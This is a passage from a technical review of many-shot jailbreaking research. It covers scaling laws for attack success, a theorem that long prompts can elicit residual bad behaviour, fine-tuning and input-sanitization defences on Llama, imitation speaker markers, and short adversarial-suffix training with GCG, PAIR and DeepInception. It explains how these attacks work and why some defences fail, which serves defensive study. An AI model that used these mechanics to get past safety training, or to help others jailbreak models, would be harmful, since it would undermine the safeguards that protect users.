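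| Share of the curve used for fitting | Bayesian law | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 |
| 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The Bayesian law has a clear advantage only when there is very little data to fit. With 10% or more of the data, the power law is as good or slightly better. It also describes complete curves slightly better, both before and after fine-tuning or DPO.

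The figures above are for a simplified Bayesian law, which has 16 constants for the five sources, while the power law has 15. The unsimplified version has 31. It described complete curves better than the power law, but when it was fitted to the first 5% of the points, its forecasts were the worst of all the formulas, with an error of 0.182. A close fit with poor forecasts is typical of a formula with too many constants.

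Results on real models are just as mixed. On the personality tests, the Bayesian law had smaller errors than the power law for the 405-billion-parameter Llama but larger errors for the 8-billion-parameter one. Both laws did badly on the HarmBench attack, the data closest to a real many-shot jailbreak, so neither is reliable there. The Bayesian law's error on HarmBench was 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and ranged from 0.35 to 1.2 for the other six models.

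Arora and colleagues say their results support, but don't prove, the idea that language models perform Bayesian inference. Some researchers instead liken learning from examples in a prompt to a temporary round of fine-tuning.

### Evidence that adds up more slowly

The weakest assumption in the odds example is that the fiftieth harmful answer counts for as much as the first. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, drop it. In their model, the logarithm of the odds after n shots is

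ln(odds) = b + γ n^d

where b is the logarithm of the starting odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and d is an exponent between 0 and 1 that makes each further shot count for less. (The paper writes the exponent as 1 − α.) The evidence still grows without limit, so the behaviour still returns, but later.

The team tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with up to 128 examples of yes/no answers in the style of five personas, three of them harmful. They also changed the starting odds directly through activation steering, adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to make a persona more or less likely. The model needed fewer examples to adopt a persona when steered towards it, and more when steered away. With long prompts, the model almost always gave the persona's answers at every steering strength in the main tests.

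This most directly supports the idea that lower starting odds delay a behaviour without preventing it, because the team changed the odds without retraining the model. The formula's predictions of the crossover point, where the persona's answer becomes the more likely one, correlated with the measured values at 0.97. Bigelow and colleagues made these predictions for steering strengths they had left out of the fit, but not for prompts longer than those they had fitted. The formula also describes averages over many prompts better than individual prompts, and it covers only behaviours with two options.

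The choice of formula matters a great deal for a developer who wants to know what a given amount of training is worth. Suppose that an attack needs 20 shots, and that training doubles the NLL of the harmful behaviour at the start, from 13.8 (one in a million) to 27.6 (one in a trillion). Each formula gives a different answer:

| Formula | Shots needed before training | Shots needed after training |
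|---|---|---|
| Equal evidence from every shot | 20 | 40 |
| Diminishing evidence, d = 0.5 | 20 | 80 |
| Power law, α = 0.25 and no floor | 20 | 320 |

All three predict that the behaviour comes back, but only the power law would lead a developer to consider the model safe if its context window had room for 100 examples.

### A theorem about long prompts

The most general form of the argument is older than many-shot jailbreaking. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any bad behaviour that still has a probability above zero after training.

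They write the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part with weight ρ and a well-behaved part with weight 1 − ρ. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and +1. The bad part has an average score of γ or lower, where γ is below zero, and it keeps to this after any prompt whatsoever. (This γ has nothing to do with the one in the previous formula.) The last ingredient is β, a lower limit on how strongly an average sentence from the bad part points to that part rather than the good one. Each such sentence multiplies the odds of the bad part by at least e^β, roughly speaking. A prompt then exists that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any small ε, and its length in sentences is

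(1/β) × [ln(1/ρ) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

As in the odds example, the weight of the bad behaviour enters only through its logarithm.

For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/ρ) at 18 to 30, which puts the bad part's weight between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. They estimated β at 5 to 20. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives prompts of one to seven sentences. These prompts are far shorter than the attacks on Claude 2.0, perhaps because the team studied milder behaviours, such as disagreeableness.

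The team also tried the prompting method from their proof on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract the bad part of a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used its text as the prompt. Their estimates implied that the chat model would start to behave badly once the prompt reached about three sentences, and it did so at around that length. This shows that the mechanism can work in practice, but because the copy is only a stand-in for the bad part, it doesn't confirm that the chat model is a mixture of two parts.

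Surprisingly, in the same test, a Llama model without safety training had a β about five times smaller than the chat model's. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning makes bad behaviour rarer but more distinct, so each bad sentence is stronger evidence. In the odds example, this could cancel the benefit of training. If training cuts the starting odds from one in a million to one in a trillion, but each shot now quadruples the odds instead of doubling them, the break-even point is still about 20 shots. The Llama 3.1 fits do not clearly support the conjecture, since E rose on the HarmBench attack and fell on all three personality tests.

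The framework also covers some defences that don't change the model's weights. If a developer puts an instruction to behave well before the user's text, the guaranteed attack grows longer in proportion to the instruction's length. Generating several answers and keeping the best-behaved one helps much less. With β at 5, choosing among 100 answers adds less than one sentence to the attack.

The theorem requires the model to contain a whole pattern of behaviour that stays bad after every possible prompt, and evidence for that pattern must keep arriving at a steady rate. A small probability of some harmful sentence does not meet the first condition. A model that had learned to refuse after reading a long harmful dialogue would break that condition, at least for dialogues of that kind. Wolf and colleagues relax the second condition in an appendix, where β may shrink as the prompt grows. The theorem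 also requires a window large enough for the prompt, and they accept that limits on prompt length could act as guardrails.

### Averaging instead of adding

In every account so far, evidence accumulates. Anil and colleagues sketch a mechanism that averages the evidence instead, in an appendix that tries to explain why power laws appear. The mechanism simplifies earlier findings on prompts with around ten examples.

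Their toy model has three stages. The early layers summarise each example at its last token. In a middle layer, a single attention head (a component that copies information between positions in the text) averages these summaries with equal weight. The later layers combine the average with the final question to produce the answer. In a prompt such as "banana→yellow, grass→green, blood→red, sky→", the average would encode the instruction to name a colour.

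With few examples, the average depends heavily on which ones the prompt happens to contain. As n grows, it settles down, and the expected success rate of an attack approaches a limit:

success rate ≈ limit + c/n

The constant c depends on how varied the examples are and how sensitive the later layers are to that variation. Attention to the start-of-text token can add another term of the same form, because that token's share of the attention shrinks as examples are added.

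The prediction can be checked against the attack success rates on Claude 2.0. Under this formula, each doubling of n closes half of the remaining gap to the limit, so the total gain after 128 shots can't exceed the gain from 64 to 128. For deceptive requests, the success rate rose by 14.5 percentage points from 64 to 128 shots, then by another 21.5 points by 205 shots. The rate for requests about illegal or regulated goods also rose more after 128 shots than the formula allows, while the results for the other two topics are consistent with it. With 256 prompts per measurement, chance could account for the excess, and the formula is only an approximation for large n. The toy model also fixes the exponent at 1 in most cases, so it doesn't explain why larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents on many tasks. Anil and colleagues left experimental tests of the mechanism to future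 work.

Arora and colleagues also argue that the toy model can't be the real mechanism, because curves that level off at both ends fit real models better than a plain power law does. The evidence doesn't justify that conclusion, since most of the differences in fit were not statistically significant and the toy model's formula was never meant to hold for very short prompts, where the curves differ most.

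The two explanations have different implications for safety training as prompts get longer. A sum of evidence grows without limit and eventually outweighs any prior above zero. An average settles, and so does the success rate, at a level that depends on how the later layers respond. If examples work mainly through averaging, a developer could keep that level low for prompts of any length by training the later layers to refuse even when the average is thoroughly harmful.

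## The 2025 Llama experiment: training that flattened the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery got the result the 2024 team had tried and failed to get. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, on about 4,000 examples. Afterwards, adding harmful shots to the prompt raised the chance of a harmful answer little or not at all. The trained model gave an acceptable answer to at least 96% of the longest attacks they tried, which had up to 48 shots. But none of these attacks was longer than the ones in the training data, so the experiment can't show whether extra shots would still have so little effect in longer prompts.

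### Speaker markers and input sanitization

If an attacker's message can include the special markers that separate speakers, the model receives the invented dialogue in exactly the same form as a real one.

Input sanitization prevents this by removing the special markers from the user's text before the model reads it. The attacker then has to imitate them with ordinary words such as "Human:" and "Assistant:", while the genuine markers correctly show the whole dialogue as a single message from the user. A model that relied only on the genuine markers would not treat any of the dialogue as its own output.

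Models also use other cues to identify who is speaking. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) divides them into content (a message's style and meaning) and structure (the tokens around it). Faking both at once generally fools models, and a many-shot jailbreak with imitation markers does this. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) adds that when style and markers conflict, style influences a model's internal representation of the speaker more.

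The 2024 results on Claude 2.0 were also discouraging for sanitization. On the insults task, Anil and colleagues tried swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them into another language, and replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes moved the intercept but not the slope. They seemed to make the attack more effective, possibly because safety training had not covered such formats. Anil and colleagues also found that a model's internal representations of unfamiliar labels became more like those of the real labels as the number of examples increased. If a model can learn what imitation labels mean from a long prompt, sanitization will be weakest against the longest attacks.

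### The training data

An attacker who meets a sanitized system will switch to imitation markers, and a model trained only on attacks with genuine markers might not recognise the new attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery therefore trained on both kinds. Half of their attacks used genuine markers, and the other half put the invented dialogue inside a user message and labelled the speakers with randomly varied imitation markers.

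Each attack had 8 to 65 shots and ended in a safe answer, either a refusal of a harmful request or a polite reply to an innocent question. The training adjusted the weights to make only this last answer more likely, not the harmful answers in the examples.

The rest of the data was harmless. It consisted of ordinary conversations and a number-sequence task that the model could solve only by learning from examples in the user's message. The number task had the same layout as an attack, with many examples inside one message, so a model that learned to ignore all such examples would have done badly on it.

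Ackerman and Panickssery updated all the model's layers in a single pass through the data, with a low learning rate. They used about 4,000 examples because in pilot runs the error on held-out data had stopped falling by that point.

### Results at the longest attacks

Three of the four test datasets contained harmful requests, and the fourth contained innocent questions that the assistant in the examples answered with insults. For each dataset, Ackerman and Panickssery chose 100 target questions and measured the NLL of the harmful answers as they raised the number of shots from 0 to 48.

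Forcing the attacker to use imitation markers flattened the original model's line on all four datasets. Training flattened it further and often removed the slope. Together, the two measures also raised the NLL. On one dataset, the trained model kept a slope of −0.011, so added shots still helped the attacker slightly. Under a power law with that exponent, doubling the number of shots lowers the NLL by less than 1%.

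They then had both models write answers to the longest attacks, which had 48 shots, or 28 for the third harmful dataset. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo each judged whether the answers were appropriate. In this table, the first number in each cell is the percentage that Claude approved and the second is the percentage that GPT-4 approved:

| Dataset | Original model, genuine markers | Trained model, genuine markers | Original model, imitation markers | Trained model, imitation markers |
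|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | 56 / 54 | 98 / 98 | 99 / 99 | 98 / 97 |
| Harmful 2 | 71 / 71 | 99 / 99 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Harmful 3 | 79 / 78 | 96 / 96 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99 |
| Insults | 4 / 3 | 100 / 97 | 27 / 46 | 99 / 98 |

On the three harmful datasets, sanitization alone stopped the attack, so training made a difference to the judged answers only when the attacker could use genuine markers. On the insults dataset, training also helped against imitation markers, because the original model still gave inappropriate answers to more than half of those attacks. The two judges differ by 19 percentage points on that rate, so its exact value is uncertain, but the improvement after training is far larger than the disagreement.

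The few remaining failures may have nothing to do with the examples in the prompt. On the first harmful dataset, the judges rejected 2% to 4% of the trained model's answers with no shots, and 2% with 48 shots. The judges also used a broad standard. They assessed whether an answer went against typical safety training, regardless of whether it would help anyone do harm. For example, they failed the original model for a plan to steal money that began with getting a job at a bank.

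With 100 prompts per test, two failures are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. Ackerman and Panickssery also used greedy decoding, in which the model always produces its most likely next token, and this could hide some risk. A model with a 70% chance of opening with a refusal and a 30% chance of opening with a harmful answer would refuse every time under greedy decoding, but with ordinary random sampling an attacker would succeed in about three tries out of ten. The flat NLL lines make a large hidden risk of this kind less likely, though they track only one fixed answer to each question.

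### What the training cost

A defence that made the model refuse everything would also score well on these attacks. To test for over-refusal, Ackerman and Panickssery gave the original and trained models 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that merely look dangerous, all from OR-Bench. The trained model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests than the original did. It also refused slightly more of the harmful ones, though that difference could be chance.

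To test in-context learning, the researchers gave both models sequences of 16 ones and zeros, each followed by a matching sequence of the words "odds" and "evens". The prompt contained no instructions, so the models had to work out the rule from 1 to 64 examples. They performed almost identically.

This evidence is better than the 2024 study's, but it comes from one task, and the training data also included a task with number sequences. A moderation task would be a harder test because the prompt would be full of correctly labeled abusive messages and would look much more like an attack.

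The trained model also scored nearly as well as the original in general conversation, averaging 7.73 against 7.85 on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which GPT-4 scores answers to open-ended questions over two turns. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a gain of 0.33 points to a loss of 0.57, which rules out a large decline but not a modest one.

The clearest cost appeared in long conversations. Ackerman and Panickssery showed the judges an answer from each model side by side, in both orders, and asked which was more appropriate. The percentages below again give Claude's verdict first:

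| Long conversation | Preferred the trained model | Preferred the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests and refusals, set 1 | 48 / 52 | 36 / 29 |
| Harmful requests and refusals, set 2 | 67 / 70 | 15 / 11 |
| Unrelated innocent questions | 23 / 20 | 52 / 59 |
| Real conversations from Chatbot Arena | 22 / 18 | 53 / 53 |

The judges liked the trained model's refusals, which addressed the particular request and often offered an alternative, while the original model tended to refuse in one stock sentence. In harmless conversations, they preferred the original model by more than two to one. Ackerman and Panickssery looked through the answers and noticed that the trained model explained less and used fewer lists.

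Ackerman and Panickssery regard this as a change of style, because the judges did not find a significant difference when they rated each answer on its own. But on the Chatbot Arena conversations, Claude approved 88% of the trained model's answers, against 93% of the original model's, and GPT-4 approved 69%, against 78%. The training may therefore have slightly reduced quality. The researchers expect that more varied harmless training data would fix the problem. This seems plausible, since 4,000 examples are few compared with the data behind the model's original style.

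### Marking the speaker inside the model

Ackerman and Panickssery had also tried to show the model who was speaking in a way that an attacker could not imitate. They used activation steering, with one direction for the user and another for the assistant. They took one vector from their earlier work on how a model recognises its own writing, and built others by comparing the activations for user and assistant markers, or for text placed inside each kind of marker.

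They varied the layers and the strength of the vectors, but every vector either was too weak to affect the attack or disrupted normal use of the prompt along with the attack.

One possible reason was that the model had never encountered such vectors and treated them as noise. So the researchers also added the vectors during fine-tuning, so that the model could learn what they meant. They tried random vectors built to avoid overlapping with the model's usual activity, and vectors that training could adjust. Neither kind reliably did better than fine-tuning alone.

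In a further attempt, they first taught the model to use the vectors on artificial tasks. The model saw random tokens, half with the user vector and half with the assistant vector, and had to repeat only the assistant's. It learned to do this perfectly, but the skill did not carry over at all to refusing many-shot attacks. The model had learned to read a signal about the speaker but evidently did not use it when deciding whether to refuse.

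These failures don't rule out other internal defences. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) made models better at separating system instructions from user text by changing position IDs, the numbers that encode each token's position in the prompt. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) found that steering a model's activations towards refusal kept working as the context grew, while a protective system prompt eventually did worse than using no protective prompt. That study tested four other jailbreaks, not the many-shot attack, and it steered directly towards refusal instead of marking the speaker.

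### The variant they dropped

Another variant flattened the NLL lines very effectively. The model learned not only from the safe answer at the end of each attack, as in the main experiment, but also by predicting some of the harmful answers that came after the first several shots of the invented dialogue. Ackerman and Panickssery hoped this would force the model to distinguish more sharply between genuine and imitation markers.

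The training might work because it breaks an assumption of the Bayesian law that Arora and colleagues derived. The model learns to expect harmful text in the examples but still answer safely itself.

The sampled answers and the tests of other abilities looked good, but Ackerman and Panickssery judged the variant "too dangerous to move forward with" because the model might be learning to behave badly. Their caution makes sense, since the training deliberately makes harmful text more likely in one setting, and safety then depends on the model never confusing that setting with its own turn.

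### How far the flat line reaches

The main evidence covers prompts of up to 48 shots, within the 65-shot maximum used in training. The 2024 team, by contrast, trained on up to 10 shots and tested its supervised version on up to 30. The Llama result therefore shows that training can flatten the curve over the lengths it covers, but not whether the effect carries over to longer attacks.

Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the line might turn downwards at higher shot counts. As evidence against this, they point out that Anil and colleagues saw no change of slope when they extended attacks into the hundreds of shots. But those attacks were on models without targeted training. The steady continuation of a steep line in those models is only weak evidence that a line flattened by training will stay flat beyond the trained lengths.

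The paper also estimates when the trained model would fail on the first harmful dataset. It estimates that jailbreaks begin at an NLL of around 1.0, and projects that the trained model's line would fall to this value at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. That is about four times the model's context window, which the paper gives as 8,192 tokens.

Meta's description of the model contradicts that window size. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta first trained its models with a window of 8K tokens and then extended it to 128K. The original Llama 3 8B, from April 2024, lacked long-context support, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from July, had it. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) also gives 128K as the window of the 8B Instruct model. At the 125 tokens per shot that the projection implies, a 128K window holds about 1,000 shots, so the projected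 failure would fall well within it.

This removes the paper's main reason for thinking an attacker couldn't cause the projected failure. It also means that Ackerman and Panickssery could have tested the projection on the same model, given enough computing power.

The figure of 256 is itself very uncertain. Recalculating it from the rounded values in the paper's results gives anything from roughly 200 to 550 shots. A nearly flat line is bound to produce such a wide range, because the number of shots at which it reaches a given NLL is proportional to

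(1 / threshold)^(1/α)

With α at 0.011, the outer exponent is about 91, so lowering the threshold by 1% multiplies the number of shots needed by about 2.5, and lowering it by 5% multiplies that number by about 100. No one can read the threshold where an attack starts to succeed that precisely from a graph.

The threshold may also be too high. Ackerman and Panickssery set it by comparing two results for the original model: nearly perfect behaviour after 48 shots with imitation markers, and 94% appropriate answers after 4 shots with genuine ones. They took the 94% as a sign that jailbreaks were beginning. But the same model gave appropriate answers only 92% to 95% of the time with no shots, so 94% looks like its ordinary rate. If the attack starts to work only at a lower NLL, the trained model would withstand more shots than projected, perhaps many more.

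The projection could also be too high or too low because it applies a threshold from the original model to the trained one. Training changed the style of the model's answers, and a change in style can itself change the NLL. The question needs a direct test with a few hundred shots.

### The original model had probably seen such attacks

Ackerman and Panickssery call their starting model "untuned", meaning that they had not yet fine-tuned it themselves. Meta had probably already trained it to resist many-shot jailbreaks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes fine-tuning on examples in which safe behaviour follows unsafe demonstrations, and reports that this neutralised even 256-shot attacks with little or no increase in refusals of harmless requests.

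In the 2025 experiment, 48 or fewer shots were enough to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct respond inappropriately to between a fifth and nearly half of the harmful requests. Dai and Patel also found that harmful examples made a Llama 3.1 8B model comply more often.

Meta's tests may have been easier to pass. Its published results focus on the 405-billion-parameter model, while the experiment used the 8-billion-parameter model. Meta also ended its attacks with a request unrelated to the examples, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery drew the examples and the final request from the same dataset. Unrelated examples can make an attack fail, as they did when Anil and colleagues put only discriminatory examples before deceptive requests to Claude 2.0. The attack regained its full strength when the examples covered a varied mix of other topics.

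Meta's account and the 2025 experiment can therefore both be accurate, but they support different conclusions about how safe the model was. The experiment's 4,000 examples may have worked so well partly because the model had already seen the attack in Meta's earlier training, and the same data might do less for a model that hadn't.

### Why the 2024 and 2025 results differ

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their success to the imitation markers in the training data. They write that without these markers, the trained model "does not generalize beyond its training set". Varying the markers could help by making the model learn something more general than a reaction to one particular format. It might learn, for example, not to treat a dialogue in the user's message as a record of its own behaviour.

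However, a failure to generalise doesn't fully explain the 2024 result. Anil and colleagues tested their model on the same kinds of dialogue they had trained it on, and the harmful slope still did not flatten. The explanation works only if varied markers also change what a model learns about the kinds of attack it was trained on.

The range of the tests can't explain the disagreement by itself either. The 2024 tests covered short attacks as well as ones longer than those in training. If training had flattened the line only for the attack lengths it covered, the line should have been level up to 10 shots and then fallen. The 2024 paper instead reports that training left the exponent largely unchanged.

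The length of the training attacks is a more plausible explanation. Short attacks with harmful requests rarely succeeded on Claude 2.0 even before this training, so there may have been little to correct. The Llama data included attacks of up to 65 shots, long enough to make the original model misbehave often, so it trained the model more directly to resist the influence of the examples.

The amount of training is an unlikely cause. Even if each of the 4,000 examples had filled an 8,192-token window, the Llama data would have totaled about 33 million tokens, compared with more than a billion in the 2024 supervised run.

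The two papers' different NLL scales don't explain the disagreement either. For answers of equal length, averaging per token divides every value by the same number, which lowers the line on log-log axes without changing its slope. The improvement also appears when answers are judged without using NLL.

The models differed too, and training that flattens the slope in an 8-billion-parameter Llama might not do so in a larger model. Ackerman and Panickssery tentatively attribute their better results with sanitization to model size as well. They suspect that the small Llama resisted some attacks with imitation markers because it couldn't make sense of them. A more capable model would follow the imitation dialogue more easily, so sanitization would protect it less and training would matter more. The contrast with 2024 is also narrower than it first appears, because the earlier test of changed labels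 used only the insults task, the one dataset where imitation markers failed to stop the attack on Llama.

There seems to be no published replication of the Llama experiment as of December 2026. Later work has explored other defences, such as the one in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026), which appends a fixed example of safe behaviour to the prompt. Because Llama's weights are public, other researchers could repeat the training with and without imitation markers, and with short and long attacks, then test each version at several hundred shots. That would distinguish between the two most plausible explanations and test whether the projected failure occurs.

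## Whether training on short attacks protects against long ones

The Llama experiment showed that training can flatten the curve up to the length of the attacks in the training data. An attacker can still write a longer prompt if it fits in the context window, and training at every length would take a lot of compute. At 125 tokens per shot, an attack that filled a million-token window would have about 8,000 shots. Four thousand training examples of that length would contain 4 billion tokens, over a hundred times the most that the Llama training could have used. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues) found that length was the main factor in whether many-shot attacks succeeded, in tests of up to 128K tokens.

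Developers would gain a lot if training on short attacks also protected against long ones. Two studies suggest that it partly does, but one tested attack strings of at most 120 tokens, and the other gives no separate score for many-shot jailbreaks.

### Adversarial training on short strings

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied suffix attacks, in which the attacker adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request. A search program chooses the tokens that make a particular harmful answer most likely. Anil and colleagues had added such a string to some of their many-shot attacks.

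Adversarial training means generating attacks against a model during training and teaching the model to resist them. Fu and colleagues generated theirs with a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It uses the model's gradients to find promising token swaps, tests a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. The training then minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = α × average of −log P(refusal | harmful request + suffix) + (1 − α) × average of −log P(good answer | ordinary request)

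The first part falls as the model becomes more likely to refuse the attacks. The second keeps the model useful on ordinary requests. The team set α, which balances the two, to 0.2. Each of the 125 training steps used 8 attacks and 56 ordinary requests, for a total of about 1,000 attacks.

Longer suffixes make the search slower. Training Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chat model, took 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes and 20.4 hours with 50-token ones.

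### The square-root result

To find out how the length of the attacks used in training affects protection, Fu and colleagues proved a theorem about a much simpler model, a transformer with one attention layer and no softmax. Each prompt contains N pairs of an input x and an output y, related by a hidden linear rule, y = w·x, that changes from prompt to prompt. The model has to work out the rule from the pairs and predict y for a final x.

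The attacker adds M more pairs to the prompt and shifts each x by up to a fixed distance, leaving y alone, so as to make the prediction as wrong as possible. The model trains against the worst attack with M_train added pairs and then faces one with M_test. Because the exact training problem was too hard to solve, the theorem covers a model that minimises an upper bound on the loss instead. Its expected error satisfies

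error ≤ O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² × M_test² / M_train⁴)

where d is the number of coordinates in x and O(·) leaves out constant factors. The lengths matter only in the last term, which grows with the fourth power of √M_test / M_train. If attacks become four times longer, the square root doubles, so doubling the trained length keeps the ratio constant:

| Trained length | Attack length | √(attack length) / trained length | Last term, relative to the first row |
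|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 400 | 1.0 | 16 |
| 40 | 400 | 0.5 | 1 |

If this held for real models, developers could match a hundredfold increase in attack length with a tenfold increase in the length of the training attacks. But the theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, and because its constants are unknown, developers can't use it to predict how long an attack a model will withstand after training on 20-token attacks. The first two terms of the bound also stay the same however long the training attacks are.

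The simplified formula assumes that the attacker's part of the prompt is at most about as long as the honest part. The full bound doesn't need this assumption. In it, the attack's effect depends on M/(N + M), the share of the pairs that the attacker controls. That share can't exceed 1, so the bound stays finite even for an infinitely long attack. This happens because the toy model averages over the examples in its prompt, much like the mechanism that Anil and colleagues sketched. Nobody has shown that large language models do the same.

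### Tests on real models

Fu and colleagues trained five open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. They used 100 harmful requests, sampled ten answers to each attack, and counted the attack as a success if a judge model found even one of the ten harmful.

They report that training on 20-token suffixes cut the success rate by at least 30% in every setting. They don't say whether they mean 30 percentage points or 30% of the original rate. A starting rate of 40% would fall to 10% in the first case and 28% in the second.

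In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026), several of the same attacks succeeded against undefended models less than 30% of the time, which would make a 30-point cut impossible. But that paper averaged over repeated tries, so the starting rates in the 2025 tests were probably higher. The relative claim is safe to rely on either way, because no success rate exceeds 100%, so a 30-point cut is always at least 30% of the original rate.

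The reduction was often much larger. These are the percentages of successful GCG attacks on a sixth model, Vicuna-13B:

| Suffix length in the test | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 92 | 94 | 99 | 96 | 98 | 96 | 99 | 98 |
| Trained on 5-token suffixes | 11 | 19 | 30 | 53 | 55 | 67 | 70 | 68 |
| Trained on 20-token suffixes | 12 | 9 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

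Training on 5-token suffixes protected the model well against attacks of that length but less well against longer ones. With training on 20-token suffixes, protection showed no sign of weakening even at 120 tokens, six times the trained length. A developer who had tested both models only on 5-token suffixes would have seen no difference between them.

As evidence for the square root, Fu and colleagues report that the success rate of GCG attacks correlated strongly with √M_test / M_train on all five main models, with coefficients above 0.7. That alone doesn't show that the square root is the right form, because success rates that simply fell as trained length grew would also produce a correlation. The Vicuna-13B results are a better test. A 5-token attack after 5-token training and an 80-token attack after 20-token training have the same square-root ratio, and they succeeded 11% and 6% of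 the time, a difference that could be chance with 100 requests. If only the plain ratio of lengths mattered, a 20-token attack after 5-token training should succeed about as often as an 80-token attack after 20-token training, but the rates were 30% and 6%. So increasing the trained length seems to lower the success rate more than increasing the attack length by the same factor raises it, at least on this model and over this range.

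The relationship was less consistent when a different search program generated the test attack. On Llama-3-8B, the correlation was weak for attacks from BEAST and absent for those from GCQ.

The training also made the models less useful. The trained models' answers won about half or more of their comparisons with answers from Davinci003, an old OpenAI model. In Fu and Wang's later tests against the same model, undefended models of the same kinds won 77% to 91%.

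### What carries over to many-shot jailbreaks

The longest suffix in these tests, 120 tokens, is about as long as a single shot in the Llama experiment, so the results provide little evidence about prompts with hundreds of shots. The theorem doesn't show that the protection extends to such prompts, because it assumes an attacker who distorts examples of the correct rule by a limited amount. The examples in a many-shot jailbreak need no distortion because they consistently demonstrate another rule, complying with harmful requests, and the theorem doesn't limit how much a model can learn from them. They also make up nearly the whole prompt, which breaks the assumption behind the square-root formula.

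Fu and colleagues tested training on short suffixes against two attacks made of readable text. DeepInception wraps the request in a fixed role-play story, and training on 20-token suffixes reduced its success rate on Vicuna-7B from 76% to 0%. In PAIR, a language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. PAIR's success rate on the same model fell from 84% to 42% after training on 20-token suffixes but only to 55% after training on 50-token suffixes, so longer suffixes gave no further protection. Many-shot jailbreaks could resemble either attack. The only direct evidence on them is discouraging, since Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 shots and still saw harmful answers become more likely as the number of shots rose to 30.

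Suffix training takes a lot of compute because of the search, whereas a developer can assemble a many-shot attack by pasting together stored questions and answers. Most of the compute for many-shot training goes to processing the long text. Suffix training can now avoid the search too. Fu and Wang used continuous adversarial training, which perturbs the numerical vectors that represent the tokens instead of searching for actual tokens. It took 13 to 18 minutes on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but Mistral-7B's win rate against Davinci003 fell from 91% to 16% with the standard version and to 29% with the version that Fu and Wang propose.

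### Safety training on long prompts

In *LongSafety*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained on long prompts and then measured how much of the benefit remained when they removed the long text. Their dataset has about 17,000 samples in eight tasks, and the average sample is 40,900 tokens long. In five of the tasks, a risky or misleading question follows harmless documents or conversations. In two others, a long document contains hidden harmful statements. The eighth task is the many-shot jailbreak, in which a safe final answer follows 10 to 200 dialogues where the assistant answers badly.

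Huang and colleagues fine-tuned six open-weight models for 1,000 steps of 8 samples each. They capped the training length at 32,000 tokens, which is shorter than the average sample, so they must have shortened or left out many samples.

They tested the models on LongSafetyBench, a set of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about long texts. The score is the percentage of questions on which the model picks the safe answer. SALAD-Bench measures safety on short prompts that include jailbreak attacks. The last two columns show averages over standard tests of general ability.

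| Model | Long-prompt safety | SALAD-Bench | Ability, short prompts | Ability, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.2 → 50.6 | 5.9 → 27.6 | 58.2 → 62.4 | 35.2 → 36.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.8 → 52.2 | 7.4 → 40.5 | 52.1 → 54.0 | 32.1 → 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.4 → 66.5 | 7.3 → 41.7 | 60.7 → 65.3 | 33.8 → 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.7 → 42.8 | 12.7 → 47.3 | 52.6 → 54.3 | 29.4 → 29.8 |
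| InternLM2.5 7B | 40.9 → 47.2 | 38.5 → 57.6 | 60.2 → 60.8 | 34.8 → 35.8 |
| InternLM3 8B | 48.4 → 56.3 | 30.3 → 66.5 | 55.4 → 58.5 | 38.6 → 39.9 |

Every average improved, but long-prompt safety rose by only 3 to 15 points, and the best model still failed to pick the safe answer on a third of the questions.

### The same questions without the long text

For the control, Huang and colleagues kept the questions and safe answers but deleted the long text around them. They also tried two existing sets of short safety data, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. In all four cases, half the training mix was LongAlign, a general dataset of long prompts, so every model was trained on some long text.

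| Safety data in the mix | Llama 3.1 8B, long-prompt safety | Qwen2.5 7B, long-prompt safety | Llama 3.1 8B, SALAD-Bench | Qwen2.5 7B, SALAD-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.2 | 51.4 | 5.9 | 7.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 44.7 | 52.3 | 12.3 | 10.7 |
| BeaverTails | 46.4 | 50.8 | 2.9 | 7.8 |
| LongSafety without the long text | 50.4 | 59.1 | 13.8 | 14.7 |
| Full LongSafety | 54.5 | 63.7 | 33.7 | 35.7 |

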